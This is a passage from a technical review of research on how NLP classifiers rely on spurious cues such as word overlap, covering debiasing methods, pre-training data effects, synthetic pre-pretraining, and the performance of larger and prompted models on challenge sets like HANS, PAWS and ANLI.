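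Ravuru and Srivastava found a larger improvement with a smaller loss of in-distribution accuracy. Their weak model's only input is whether each pair has certain surface features, such as high overlap or negation. BERT's HANS score rose from 52.4% to 63.8%, and to 65.0% when they also gave more weight to rare combinations of feature and label, such as high overlap with non-entailment. MNLI accuracy stayed within 1.2 points of the original. RoBERTa started at 74.5% on HANS and gained 4.1 points from the weighted version. Much of BERT's larger gain comes from its low starting score, since 63.8% is about what Rajaee and colleagues' BERT reached with ordinary fine-tuning.

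### Interpolated learning

In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning*, Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller (2025) change the vectors that the classifier computes during training, rather than changing the text or weights of the examples.

1. Train a small model, TinyBERT, on the task. Call the pairs it gets wrong minority examples and the rest majority examples.
2. For each majority example, pick a random minority example with the same label.
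3. Mix the vectors that the main classifier computes for the two examples.
4. Train the classifier to predict their shared label from the mixture.

If f(x) is the vector for a majority example and f(m) the vector for a minority example, the mixture is

z = (1 − λ) · f(x) + λ · f(m)

The program draws λ at random between 0 and 0.5, so the majority example always contributes at least half of the mixture. For instance, it might mix a high-overlap entailment with one that has few shared words. The mixture has a weaker overlap signal but is still labeled entailment, which encourages the classifier to use features that the two examples have in common.

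BERT-base's accuracy rose from 62.4% to 75.6% on HANS and from 33.8% to 56.9% on PAWS. Ordinary accuracy fell by only 0.3 points on MNLI and 0.4 on QQP, and training on MNLI took five hours instead of four. Eight other models, most of them larger, gained 4 to 7 points on HANS and 9 to 17 on PAWS.

The next table compares results for BERT-base. Starting scores on HANS range from 52.4% to 63.9%, so gains from different studies are not directly comparable.

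| Change to fine-tuning | Study | MNLI (%) | HANS (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 epochs instead of 3 | Rajaee and colleagues | 84.2 → 83.4 | 63.9 → 65.8 |
| Multi-task training | Tu and colleagues | 84.5 → 83.7 | 62.5 → 68.2 |
| Second round on hard pairs | Rajaee and colleagues | 84.2 → 82.7 | 63.9 → 73.8 |
| Product of experts | Rajaee and colleagues | 84.2 → 80.0 | 63.9 → 66.9 |
| Product of experts | Korakakis and colleagues | 84.9 → 83.8 | 62.4 → 69.7 |
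| Product of experts | Ravuru and Srivastava | within 1.2 points | 52.4 → 63.8 |
| Interpolated learning | Korakakis and colleagues | 84.9 → 84.6 | 62.4 → 75.6 |

Interpolated learning has the best HANS score in the table and the smallest loss on MNLI, but there are reasons for caution. Korakakis and colleagues give only overall HANS accuracy, so it is unclear whether the method avoids the loss on entailments that Rajaee and colleagues saw with product-of-experts training. Korakakis and colleagues also found that ordinary BERT fell from 84.9% to 41.8% on MNLI when they made 5% of the training labels wrong. So few wrong labels would normally do much less damage, which suggests a problem with those runs.

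They also measured how easily a separate program could detect high overlap from the classifier's internal vectors. On their scale, where higher means easier, ordinary BERT scored 2.9, interpolated learning 2.7 and product-of-experts training 3.9. The scores for BERT and interpolated learning are too close to distinguish, given a standard deviation of 0.3. The product-of-experts result shows that a classifier can do better on HANS even though its vectors contain clearer information about overlap. This fits Joshi and colleagues' view that a good classifier should use overlap without treating it as enough to establish entailment.

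Among these studies, only Korakakis and colleagues report a result for QNLI. On question-and-sentence pairs from a different source than the training data, their method raised accuracy from 77.1% to 81.2%, while three competing methods gained less than half a point. These pairs do not specifically test word overlap, so the improvement may have another cause.

### Stating the rule in words

All these methods need some examples where the cue fails. If the training data have none, a written instruction may help the model choose the right rule. Gao, Zhang and colleagues tested this in *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026), using 200 arithmetic examples whose answers fit two rules equally well, the first number plus two and the second number minus two.

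After ordinary fine-tuning, Llama 3.1 8B followed the first rule in 65.3% of test cases where the rules gave different answers, and the second rule in 34.7%. Gao and colleagues then added two terms to the training loss:

L = L₀ + λ(L₊ − γL₋)

L₀ is the ordinary loss. L₊ is the loss when the prompt also contains a correct instruction, such as to use only the first number, and L₋ is the loss when the prompt contains a misleading instruction instead. Training lowers L, which makes the correct answer more likely after the correct instruction and less likely after the misleading one. The constants λ and γ set the strength of these two effects. After this training, the model was tested with no instruction in the prompt. It followed the intended rule in 96.3% of cases when that was the first rule, and in 100% when it was the second.

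The results were more modest on a more realistic task, in which the model had to diagnose patients from written case descriptions. Some descriptions included a suggested diagnosis, which was right in 70% of the training cases that had one and always wrong in the test. The method raised accuracy from 37.0% to 45.2% when the misleading suggestion was present, but the model scored 68.2% on the same cases without the suggestion. Unlike interpolated learning, the method also requires someone to identify the misleading cue in advance.

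## How much pre-training, and on what text, makes a model prefer structure to surface cues?

Without a written instruction like the one Gao and colleagues used, a model's inductive bias determines which rule it learns when several fit the fine-tuning data equally well. Several experiments measure how pre-training shapes this bias by fine-tuning models on data that fit both a rule about grammar and a rule about surface features, such as which word comes first, and then checking which rule the models learned. Models need far more pre-training text to prefer the grammatical rule than to be able to learn it. The kind of text also seems to matter, but the evidence is weaker. Most of these experiments use single sentences, so they provide only indirect evidence about word overlap.

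### Fine-tuning data that fit two rules

Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, built MSGS (the Mixed Signals Generalization Set), which has 20 classification tasks. Each task combines one of four linguistic features with one of five surface features. The linguistic features are:

- The main verb ends in "-ing".
- The sentence has an adjective.
- It has an irregular past-tense verb.
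- It has the construction in "Sue is eager to sleep", as opposed to "Sue is likely to sleep".

The surface features are whether the sentence contains "the", starts with "the", has "the" before "a", is longer than a certain length, or starts every word with a capital letter.

The two features always point to the same label in the training sentences but to opposite labels in the test sentences, where the linguistic feature gives the correct one. The table shows a task that combines the form of the main verb with the presence of "the".

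| Used for | Sentence | Main verb in "-ing"? | Contains "the"? | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | These men weren't hating that this person who sang tunes destroyed the vase. | yes | yes | 1 |
| Training | These men hated that this person who sang tunes was destroying some vase. | no | no | 0 |
| Test | These reports that all students built that school were impressing some children. | yes | no | 1 |
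| Test | These reports that all students were building the school had impressed some children. | no | yes | 0 |

All four sentences have a verb in "-ing", so a classifier has to work out which verb is the main one to follow the linguistic rule. The test sentences also come from different templates, so memorising the training patterns doesn't help.

The linguistic bias score is the Matthews correlation between a classifier's predictions and the correct labels on the test sentences:

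score = (TP · TN − FP · FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and TN are the numbers of sentences correctly labelled 1 and 0, and FP and FN are the numbers wrongly labelled 1 and 0. Suppose the test has 100 sentences with each label. A classifier that always follows the linguistic rule scores 1, and one that always follows the surface rule scores −1. One that gets 75 of each label right scores (75 · 75 − 25 · 25) / 10,000 = 0.5. If a classifier always gives the same label, the formula divides by zero, and by the usual convention the score is set to 0. A constant answer therefore doesn't look like reliance on a cue in MSGS, though it can in QNLI-Adv.

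### Learning a feature and preferring it

Warstadt and colleagues tested 13 RoBERTa models. They pre-trained 12 of these themselves on text from Wikipedia and self-published books, with three models each on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words. The thirteenth was the standard RoBERTa-base, whose pre-training text they estimate at 30 billion words. They did 3,471 fine-tuning runs in total, covering all the tasks, three learning rates and different numbers of counterexamples.

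They first checked whether each model could learn each feature when nothing else predicted the label. Most models did this almost perfectly, even with little pre-training, but those pre-trained on fewer than 100 million words did poorly on the tasks about adjectives and about "eager" and "likely". The researchers left out a model's later results for any feature it had failed to learn in this check.

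When a surface rule and a linguistic rule both fit the training data, models pre-trained on up to a billion words mostly chose the surface rule. RoBERTa-base leaned towards the linguistic rule but still chose the surface rule much of the time. When the surface feature was the presence of "the", RoBERTa-base was the only model that usually followed the grammar, even though that word predicted every training label.

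The preference also depended on the surface cue. Most models ignored sentence length, even without counterexamples, but strongly favoured capitalisation. So a model's bias on one surface feature does not reliably predict its bias on another. MSGS also has no feature that compares two sentences.

Chiang and Lee's English model was pre-trained on 118 million tokens, well within the range where the MSGS models preferred surface cues. Its QNLI-Adv score may therefore understate what pre-training on English can do.

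### Fewer counterexamples after more pre-training

In further runs, Warstadt and colleagues replaced 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the training sentences with counterexamples, which follow the linguistic rule but break the surface rule. In a training set of 10,000 sentences, that is 10, 30 or 100 sentences.

| Words of pre-training | Preference without counterexamples | Share of counterexamples at which the linguistic rule takes over |
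|---|---|---|
| 1 million | surface | never fully, even at 1% |
| 10 million | surface | between 0.3% and 1% |
| 100 million | surface | between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion | surface | between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| about 30 billion | mixed | already partly at 0% |

The table shows the overall pattern, but individual tasks can differ from it. In the task that combines irregular verbs with capitalisation, RoBERTa-base needed 10 counterexamples in 10,000 sentences, while the models pre-trained on 100 million and 1 billion words needed 100.

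These results fit Tu and colleagues' conclusion that pre-training helps a model learn from a few counterexamples. The results also show that models need fewer counterexamples as pre-training increases. MNLI's 727 non-entailments with complete overlap are about 0.2% of its training pairs, which is in the range where the billion-word models switched. The comparison is loose because entailment is a much harder task. Warstadt and colleagues expect that models need more text to learn and prefer the features that decide entailment, which draw on meaning and world knowledge as well as grammar.

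The evidence is weakest for the largest amounts of pre-training text. Only one model was pre-trained on more than a billion words, and it came from a single run. Its text also included news and web pages, which the other models' text did not. The researchers also considered smaller networks for the smaller corpora, so some of the apparent effect of data may be due to model size.

### Model design can make up for some missing text

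Models can sometimes learn to prefer linguistic rules without training on billions of words. The BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train language models on at most 10 million or 100 million words, includes a shortened version of MSGS. *Not all layers are equally as important* (2023) explains that five of this version's tasks check whether a model can learn the features, and six measure which features it prefers.

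*Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) reports that most entries preferred surface features. Models trained on 100 million words generally scored higher than comparable models trained on 10 million. Scores also varied widely by task. MLSM, an entry trained on 10 million words, had scores ranging from −0.99 to 0.31.

ELC-BERT, a variant of BERT in which each layer learns how much to take from each earlier layer, was an exception. Its MSGS scores were high on average and sometimes well above those of Llama 2, a much larger model with far more pre-training. *Mean BERTs make erratic language teachers* (2023) reproduces the official results, in which ELC-BERT averaged 47.2 out of 100 on MSGS with 100 million words of pre-training and 29.4 with 10 million. BabyStories, another entry with 100 million words, averaged 0.2.

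The amounts of pre-training in the study by Warstadt and colleagues are therefore specific to RoBERTa and its training method. ELC-BERT led BabyStories by 47 points, much more than the 18 points it gained from ten times as much text. The layers may not account for all of that lead, because the entries also differed in other ways.

### Speech to children and other simple text

Mueller and Linzen (2023), in *How to Plant Trees in LMs*, varied both the amount and the kind of pre-training text. They fine-tuned T5, which takes text as input and generates text as output, to turn statements into yes/no questions. In English this means moving an auxiliary verb, such as "can" or "has", to the front.

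In the fine-tuning sentences, the main clause's auxiliary always comes first, so moving the main auxiliary and moving the first auxiliary produce the same question. The test sentences separate the two rules by adding a clause to the subject. For "The yak that has eaten can sleep", moving the main auxiliary produces "Can the yak that has eaten sleep?", while moving the first auxiliary produces "Has the yak that eaten can sleep?" The score is the share of outputs that start with the main auxiliary. A second task, turning active sentences into passive ones, has a similar ambiguity about which noun to move.

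The table gives results for one network design with eight encoder layers and eight decoder layers. Mueller and Linzen pre-trained it once on each corpus and fine-tuned it five times.

| Pre-training text | Words | Questions (%) | Passives (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech to children | 5 million | 73 | 99 |
| Wikipedia | 10 million | 46 | – |
| Wikipedia | 100 million | 27 | 98 |
| Wikipedia and speech to children | 105 million | 20 | 99 |
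| Web pages (C4) | 100 million | 67 | 100 |
| Web pages and speech to children | 105 million | 60 | 100 |

Pre-training on five million words of speech to children worked better than pre-training on twice as much Wikipedia text, at every network size and depth tested. The speech model succeeded on well over half of the questions. To match it, a model needed about 100 million words of web pages or of Simple Wikipedia, an edition with easier vocabulary and shorter sentences, or a billion words of ordinary Wikipedia. Adding the speech to a larger corpus didn't help.

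Mueller and Linzen suggest that simple text may make grammar easier to learn because it repeats the same words in many contexts and has more short sentences with an obvious structure. But adults ask children many questions, whereas an encyclopedia has hardly any, so the speech model may have done well partly because it had already seen many sentences of the kind it had to write. Web pages also contain more questions than Wikipedia, which could help explain why they worked better as training text. The English model's success on QNLI-Adv may have the same explanation.

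Simple Wikipedia is better evidence that simplicity itself helps, because it is also an encyclopedia, and models pre-trained on it still did better than those pre-trained on ordinary Wikipedia at the same size. The passive task can't show whether simplicity helps, because nearly every model in the table gets almost all the passives right.

Chance also seems to have played a part. Performance on questions fell from 46% to 27% when the Wikipedia corpus grew from 10 million to 100 million words, though more text should have improved it. With only one pre-training run per corpus, the drop could be random variation between runs. The first comparison also slightly favoured the speech corpus, because Mueller and Linzen chose the length of pre-training that gave the best results on these tasks after training on speech, and used the same length for Wikipedia.

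RoBERTa-base was trained on more text, and a wider range of it, than the models trained on a billion words. If the gap between web pages and Wikipedia is real, the web pages may account for some of RoBERTa-base's stronger preference for grammar on MSGS.

In a separate comparison of publicly available T5 models, Mueller and Linzen found that depth mattered more than width. In a linear fit to accuracy on the question task, adding parameters through more layers raised accuracy about five times as steeply as adding them through longer word vectors. The models were all pre-trained on the same 34 billion words of web text, so the data doesn't explain the difference.

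*A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) casts doubt on the benefit of training on speech to children. It compares published models and finds that similar designs get similar benchmark scores whether or not their text resembles what children hear. One of the benchmarks, BLiMP, tests whether a model assigns a higher probability to the grammatical sentence in a pair. Because the models come from different studies, this comparison is less controlled than Mueller and Linzen's, but it covers broader tests. The advantage of speech to children may be limited to tasks like forming questions.

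### Pre-training on shuffled sentences

If pre-training teaches a model to prefer grammar, scrambling the grammar of the pre-training text should harm the model. Pham and colleagues had shuffled words only when testing finished classifiers. In *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021) shuffled the words within every sentence of 16 gigabytes of books and Wikipedia text before pre-training. No word could keep its place, so "The doctor paid the actor" might become "paid the actor doctor the". The model could still learn which words occur together, but it could seldom learn who did what to whom.

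The researchers pre-trained RoBERTa-base three times on each version of the text and fine-tuned it on ordinary, unshuffled task data.

| Pre-training | QNLI (%) | MNLI (%) | PAWS, Wikipedia part (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal text | 92.5 | 86.1 | 94.5 |
| Shuffled, keeping groups of four words | 91.7 | 83.8 | 94.3 |
| Shuffled word by word | 89.1 | 82.6 | 89.7 |
| Normal text, but no information on word positions | 77.6 | 63.4 | 57.2 |
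| Random words with natural frequencies | 66.9 | 71.9 | 58.6 |
| None | 62.2 | 65.7 | 56.6 |

Completely shuffling the word order of the pre-training text lowered scores by only 3.4 points on QNLI and 4.8 on PAWS. Sinha and colleagues conclude that pre-training helps mostly by teaching a model which words tend to occur together, and that the model can learn what it needs to know about word order from fine-tuning.

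The models pre-trained on shuffled text were fine-tuned on PAWS itself, not on QQP. Word overlap is high in both classes of PAWS, so it is of little use as a cue. The scores therefore show that such a model can learn to use word order if the task requires it, but not which rule it would choose if word overlap also worked.

A model without position information scores 77.6% on QNLI. It receives the words but not their order. Because RoBERTa marks the boundary between the two texts only with separators, the model can't distinguish the question's words from the other text's, but it can still detect that a word occurs twice. The models that Chiang and Lee pre-trained on Kannada and on structured artificial corpora scored between 71% and 79%, so a model can reach those scores with little or no knowledge of how the words fit together.

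Sinha and colleagues also shuffled the words in the fine-tuning data and tested on normal sentences. Accuracy fell only slightly on QNLI and QQP but noticeably on the other tasks, especially PAWS, RTE and the grammar task CoLA. Models seem to need little word-order information for QNLI at any stage, which agrees with Pham and colleagues' finding that shuffling a question's words seldom changes a model's answer.

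Pre-training on shuffled text reduced accuracy far more when the researchers tested models without fine-tuning. In one test, the model had to choose the singular or plural form of a verb when another noun stood between the verb and its subject. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. Models scored 91.2% after normal pre-training and 59.0% after pre-training on text shuffled word by word. Two models can therefore score within a few points of each other on QNLI even when one handles grammar much better.

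### Harder tasks show the damage

Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022), in *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*, give two reasons not to conclude that word order is unimportant in pre-training. The first is that the shuffled text kept some word order. RoBERTa splits uncommon words into pieces, and Sinha and colleagues shuffled the words before this step, so the pieces of each word stayed together in the right order. The model could learn from them that neighbouring positions are related. Short sentences also keep some of their original word pairs by chance.

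To measure how much word-order information remained, Ravishankar and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the models' word vectors to decide which of two words came first in a normal sentence. With 10,000 examples, it was right 80.4% of the time for the normal model, 71.8% for the model trained on shuffled text, and 50.2%, no better than guessing, for the model without position information.

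Their second reason is that GLUE is too easy. They fine-tuned the same models on WinoGrande and on tasks from SuperGLUE, GLUE's harder successor.

| Task | What the model does | Normal text | Shuffled text | No positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPA | picks the likelier cause or effect | 61.6 | 59.7 | 55.6 |
| BoolQ | answers a yes/no question about a passage | 77.6 | 72.4 | 66.0 |
| WinoGrande | decides whom or what a sentence refers to | 62.9 | 55.7 | 52.7 |
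| Winograd schemas | decides whether a pronoun refers to a given noun | 73.5 | 62.9 | 63.1 |
| ReCoRD | fills in a missing name in a news item | 73.5 | 61.1 | 23.8 |

The figures are percentages of correct answers, except for ReCoRD, where they are F1 scores. The average gap between normal and shuffled pre-training was 8.1 points on the tasks that Ravishankar and colleagues class as more sensitive to context, compared with 3.3 points on GLUE. On the Winograd schemas, the shuffled model did no better than the one without positions. In a typical schema, "Sid explained his theory to Mark but he couldn't convince him", the reader needs word order to know who did the explaining, and therefore who "he" is.

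The division into sensitive and less sensitive tasks isn't always clear. Ravishankar and colleagues put MultiRC, a reading task, in the less sensitive group because its F1 score fell by only 1.6 points. But a stricter score, which requires every answer to a question to be right, fell from 21.9 to 15.0.

Two of the tasks with the largest gaps, WinoGrande and ReCoRD, had been filtered to remove easy items. WinoGrande was filtered with AFLite, which Le Bras and colleagues applied to QNLI. Ravishankar and colleagues take this as a sign that filtering removed items that models could solve from word associations alone. They also suggest that shuffled pre-training does little harm on GLUE because models fine-tuned on tasks such as MNLI rely on cues like word overlap anyway.

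That explanation fits the results for QNLI, but neither team tested it directly. Both measured how well models did on a task after training on that task. Fine-tuning the shuffled models on MNLI and then testing them on HANS would show whether they rely on word overlap more than normal models do.

### Bracket languages before natural text

Chiang and Lee used artificial corpora instead of natural text. More recent studies use them for a short first stage, sometimes called pre-pretraining, and then train on natural text as usual. All five studies below report that some artificial corpora work better than others or than no artificial corpus, but none tests which cues a model relies on after fine-tuning.

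| Study | Artificial data | Main result | Measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papadimitriou and Jurafsky | nested or crossing brackets | crossing brackets prepare a model best | prediction of text |
| Hu and colleagues | nested or crossing brackets, copied sequences | same loss with 33% fewer tokens | loss, grammar, repeated lists |
| Jiang and colleagues | output of simple programs | same loss with 14% to 45% less natural data | loss, grammar, GLUE, code, commonsense |
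| Guo and colleagues | output of random networks | same loss with up to 49% less natural text | loss, last word of a passage |
| Budnikov and Yamshchikov | brackets in shuffled blocks | better than plain nested brackets | loss, simple gap-filling |

The loss measures how low a probability a model assigns to the words that actually come next, so lower is better. Perplexity is the same measure on another scale. A perplexity of 20 means the model's uncertainty equals that of a choice among 20 equally likely words.

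In *Injecting structural hints*, Papadimitriou and Jurafsky (2023) compared models pre-trained on four artificial languages. The first was a nested bracket language, as in ([{}]), similar to Chiang and Lee's nested corpus. The second was a crossing language, in which every bracket closes but the pairs may overlap, as in ([{])}. To make the comparison fair, they matched the distances between paired brackets in these two languages. The third language repeated each run of ten random tokens, and the fourth was completely random. They then trained each model on Wikipedia text in English, Japanese and Basque.

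In all three human languages, crossing brackets led to the lowest perplexity, followed by nested brackets, repetition and random tokens. Making 1% of the nested corpus cross lowered perplexity by an average of 5 points, and making 10% cross lowered it by 9.

These gains don't necessarily carry over to classification. In Chiang and Lee's experiments, crossing pairs were no better than nested ones for QNLI. Papadimitriou and Jurafsky found that pre-training on random tokens worked better if some tokens were much more common than others, as words are in natural text. But Chiang and Lee found that matching English word frequencies didn't help on QNLI. Papadimitriou and Jurafsky acknowledge that perplexity is a coarse measure and doesn't show what a model has improved at.

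Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025) also studied grammar in *Between Circuits and Chomsky*. They argue that a good artificial language should be hierarchical and that the model should be able to learn it well enough to handle sequences longer than those it was trained on. Crossing brackets meet both conditions and worked best. A billion-parameter model normally reached its final loss after 1.63 billion tokens of web text. If it trained on about 30 million tokens of brackets first, it reached the same loss after 1.10 billion tokens in total, so each bracket token replaced roughly 17 tokens of web text. Too much training on the artificial language did harm, however.

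In experiments with a smaller model, training on any of the four artificial languages improved the BLiMP score, while training on the same amount of extra web text did not. One of the four, in which each sequence consists of a string and its copy, improved grammar without improving the loss, so a study that reports only the loss provides little evidence about grammar or cues.

Hu and colleagues also found that the model keeps using what it learned from brackets. They identified the half of its attention heads that mattered most for the brackets, trained the model on web text and then disabled the other half. The model had lower loss and did better on grammar than models with a random half disabled.

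Training on brackets could help or hurt a model on a task such as QNLI. Heads that learned to find a bracket's partner might help the model work out which words belong together in a sentence. They might also make it easier to match words between a question and a sentence, as do the heads that Pham and colleagues found. Models trained on crossing brackets also did best on a test in which a list of words appears twice and the model must predict the second copy, so they are good at finding repeated words. A model could improve on BLiMP while coming to rely more on word overlap.

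### Simple programs, random networks and noisy text

Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Pretraining*, widened the range of artificial data to include the output of simple operations, such as sorting a sequence, removing duplicates (so that 7 3 7 9 3 becomes 7 3 9), and merging two sequences without duplicates. With 2.1 million such tokens, about 0.3% of the amount of natural text, a model reached its usual loss on web pages using 55% of the normal data. It needed 67% for computer code and 86% for mathematics, where the artificial stage was somewhat longer. Larger models, with up to 1.3 billion parameters, also benefited.

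In tests on small tasks such as addition and sorting, shuffling the artificial sequences removed their benefit, so their structure was essential. Training models first on nested brackets raised their accuracy at finding one item in a long list from about 10% to 98%.

Of the five studies, Jiang and colleagues' comes closest to testing cues, because they fine-tuned their models on GLUE and found that the advantage persisted. But a model can also raise its GLUE scores by using a spurious cue more effectively, and practice in spotting duplicates might help it do so.

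Guo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Pre-Pre-Training Improves Language Model Robustness to Noisy Pre-Training Data*, used sequences from 1,000 small neural networks with random weights. Each network writes one token at a time:

hₜ = A · e(xₜ₋₁) + W · hₜ₋₁ + b

P(xₜ) = softmax(C · hₜ + d)

Here e(xₜ₋₁) identifies the previous token, and hₜ is a list of 64 numbers that carries information forward from earlier tokens. The random values in A, W, C, b and d never change. Each token depends on those before it, so a language model has something to learn even though the output looks like noise.

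After 65 million such tokens, Guo and colleagues switched the model to web text in which they had replaced some sequences with random tokens. When 15% of the sequences were random, a billion-parameter model reached the usual final loss with 49% less natural text. During training, the model learned to give less weight to links between corrupted tokens.

Robustness to random tokens is different from resistance to spurious cues. A model can ignore random tokens without predicting any worse, but a spurious cue improves its predictions during training, so training reinforces use of the cue. The researchers measured only the loss and how well the model predicted the last word of a passage, so their results can't show whether one kind of robustness leads to the other.

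Budnikov and Yamshchikov (2025), in *Transfer of Structural Knowledge from Synthetic Languages*, show how much a model can learn from structure alone. They trained a model with 8 million parameters on a synthetic language that combines crossing brackets with Chiang and Lee's idea of shuffled blocks, then adapted only its token vectors, some scaling values and its last layer to English. They tested it on simple gap-filling questions, where the score is how much more probability the model gives the right word than the wrong one, on a logarithmic scale. The average was 0.23 for the combined language, 0.22 for plain crossing brackets and 0.16 for nested brackets, compared with 0.44 for a model of the same size trained on English from the start. The combined language's lead over crossing brackets is tiny for a test of only 120 questions.

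Developers usually filter noisy text from pre-training data, and they choose how much code and how many languages to include. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to vary any of these choices and then test the fine-tuned models on HANS or a similar challenge set. Zhang and Pavlick tested on HANS but varied only the fine-tuning data.

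## Do larger and newer models still follow these cues?

Most of the classifiers described so far are fine-tuned versions of BERT or RoBERTa, with at most 355 million parameters. Models with billions of parameters do much better on some challenge sets, including the subject-object swaps in HANS, but increasing size alone hasn't stopped models from relying on word overlap. Newer models that answer from a written prompt, without fine-tuning on the task, still do better when the hypothesis contains cues, though they also do well on pairs without them.

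### Fine-tuned models with up to 13 billion parameters

In *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023) repeated the field's usual tests on newer models. They collected the pairings of training and test sets from 177 papers published between 2020 and 2022, and kept 101 pairings after filtering. They fine-tuned 19 models with 60 million to 13 billion parameters.

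On 14 of the pairings, at least one model scored above 90% on ordinary test data and lost no more than three points on the other test set. Gupta and colleagues advise against further work on those pairings. But many challenge sets were still difficult. The table gives the best score of any model with at least 85% in-distribution accuracy.

| Challenge set | Best accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| HANS, lexical overlap | 98.9 |
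| HANS, constituent | 71.2 |
| HANS, subsequence | 70.3 |
| SNLI pairs that a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong | 85.5 |
| SNLI pairs that people edited to change the label | 82.9 |
| ANLI, rounds 1, 2 and 3 | 66.0, 53.5, 49.6 |
| PAWS, Quora part | 50.9 |

Half of the pairs in each part of HANS are entailments, so the model that scored 98.9% on lexical overlap got at least 97.8% of the non-entailments right. On the other two parts, a model that scores about 70% and labels every entailment correctly must get more than half of the non-entailments wrong. Large models can correctly reject the inference from "The judge called the lawyer" to "The lawyer called the judge", but they often still label "The doctor near the actor danced" as entailing "The actor danced".

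The order of difficulty is the same for small models. In 2026, Ravuru and Srivastava fine-tuned BERT, which scored 9.5% on non-entailment examples with lexical overlap, 5.3% on those with constituents and 1.4% on those with subsequences. Product-of-experts training raised these scores to 54.3%, 29.0% and 15.3%.

On PAWS, T5 with 11 billion parameters scored 50.8%, below the 56.6% of the far smaller ELECTRA model that Bandel and colleagues tested. Both scores are below the roughly 72% that a model would get by always answering "not a paraphrase".

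For QNLI, Gupta and colleagues paired each question with the distracting sentence that Jia and Liang had added to its paragraph, and labelled the pair non-entailment. T5-Large had the smallest drop in accuracy, from 94.4% on ordinary QNLI to 79.7% on these pairs. Its 94.4% accuracy means it labelled at most 11.2% of ordinary non-entailments as entailment, but it gave that label to 20.3% of the distracting sentences. These sentences mislead it, most likely because they share words with the question.

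Mistral-7B, prompted with a few examples instead of fine-tuned, scored 71.3% on the distracting sentences but only 55.8% on ordinary QNLI. The ordinary score matters here because the model probably answers "non-entailment" too often, which is the correct answer for the added sentences.

Better training data may help more than a larger model. When Gupta and colleagues trained the largest T5 on WANLI, an entailment dataset that crowdworkers and a language model wrote together, accuracy did not drop on any part of HANS. But the model's ordinary accuracy was only 78.3%, which left less room for a drop.

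Models fine-tuned for QQP were also given 53 small tests of basic skills, such as handling negation or the order of events. All the models scored above 89% on QQP, but none scored above 95% on even half of the small tests. Larger models generally did better, though accuracy on some tests fell by 10 points from one size to the next. The 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 did no better than the 11-billion-parameter T5.

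### Text attacks are weaker than they seem

Gupta and colleagues question the attack methods behind test sets such as AdvGLUE. Researchers usually report the share of correctly classified items for which an attack finds an edit that changes the model's answer. Gupta and colleagues count an attack as successful only if three conditions hold:

- The model's answer to the edited item is wrong.
- The edit has not changed the correct label.
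- A separate detector takes the edited item for ordinary text.

TextFooler attacks a model by replacing important words with possible synonyms. Its success rate against a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on MNLI is 94.9% by the usual measure but 6% by the new one. For three of the five attacks tested on MNLI, about 40% of the edits changed the correct label.

The 6% figure comes from a case that favours the defence, because Gupta and colleagues trained the detector on TextFooler's own output. They also used GPT-4 to label the edited items, and they estimate that 10% to 20% of its labels are wrong. Even so, a high success rate by the usual measure is poor evidence that a model is fragile.

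### Training from a prompt

Fine-tuning on hundreds of thousands of pairs gives a model many chances to learn spurious cues. Kavumba, Takahashi and Oda (2022), in *Are Prompt-based Models Clueless?*, tested whether a model trained on very few pairs avoids learning them. Like Rajaee and colleagues, they had the model choose a label by filling in a masked word, but they used RoBERTa-large and trained it on 16 MNLI examples per label.

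The model scored 98.7% on the HANS entailments and 7.4% on the non-entailments. With SNLI examples instead, it scored 91.3% and 31.7%. As with BERT, a few dozen examples are enough for the model to associate overlap with entailment.

Models seem to need more training examples to learn cues that don't involve a comparison. In COPA, the cause-and-effect task, a model can recognise some of the correct answers without reading the premise. With up to 32 training examples, RoBERTa did about equally well on questions with and without such cues. With 100 examples, it scored 84.6% on questions with the cues and 80.0% on those without.

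### Scores of prompted models in November 2026

Larger language models can answer from a prompt without further training. The most recent comparison on the older entailment sets is Talman and Chatzikyriakidis's *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026). They gave eight models a premise and a hypothesis and asked for one word: entailment, neutral or contradiction. Seven answered directly, while Grok 4.7 reasoned first.

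They also tested how well the models coped when a program had deleted all the nouns. Take the hypothesis "The differential will not grow". Without nouns it becomes "The will not grow", which tells a reader almost nothing but keeps the word "not", a common sign of contradiction in MNLI. The measure is the share of above-chance accuracy that survives:

R = 100 · (s − c) / (s₀ − c)

RoBERTa scored 87.8% on normal MNLI pairs and 72.8% after the nouns were deleted. Chance is 33.3%, so the model kept about 72% of its above-chance accuracy (39.5 of 54.5 points).

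| Model | MNLI (%) | ANLI, mean of three rounds (%) | R without nouns, MNLI | R without nouns, ANLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 87.8 | 56.1 | 72 | 24 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 88.9 | 75.2 | 63 | 29 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 89.3 | 61.6 | 70 | 19 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 88.8 | 51.4 | 68 | 14 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 67.2 | 55.6 | 47 | 25 |
| GPT-4o | 81.5 | 71.4 | 56 | 26 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.2 | 57.7 | 49 | 25 |
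| Mistral Large 3 | 80.7 | 63.6 | 36 | 23 |
| Grok 4.7 | 71.8 | 77.9 | 43 | 38 |

Grok 4.7 and Qwen3.8 score about 20 points higher than RoBERTa on ANLI, even though RoBERTa was trained on it. Part of that lead exists because people wrote the second and third rounds to fool RoBERTa. The table also doesn't show the best AI performance on ANLI in late 2026, because GPT-4o dates from 2024, stronger models such as GPT-6.2 Astra are missing, and all but one of the models had to answer without reasoning.

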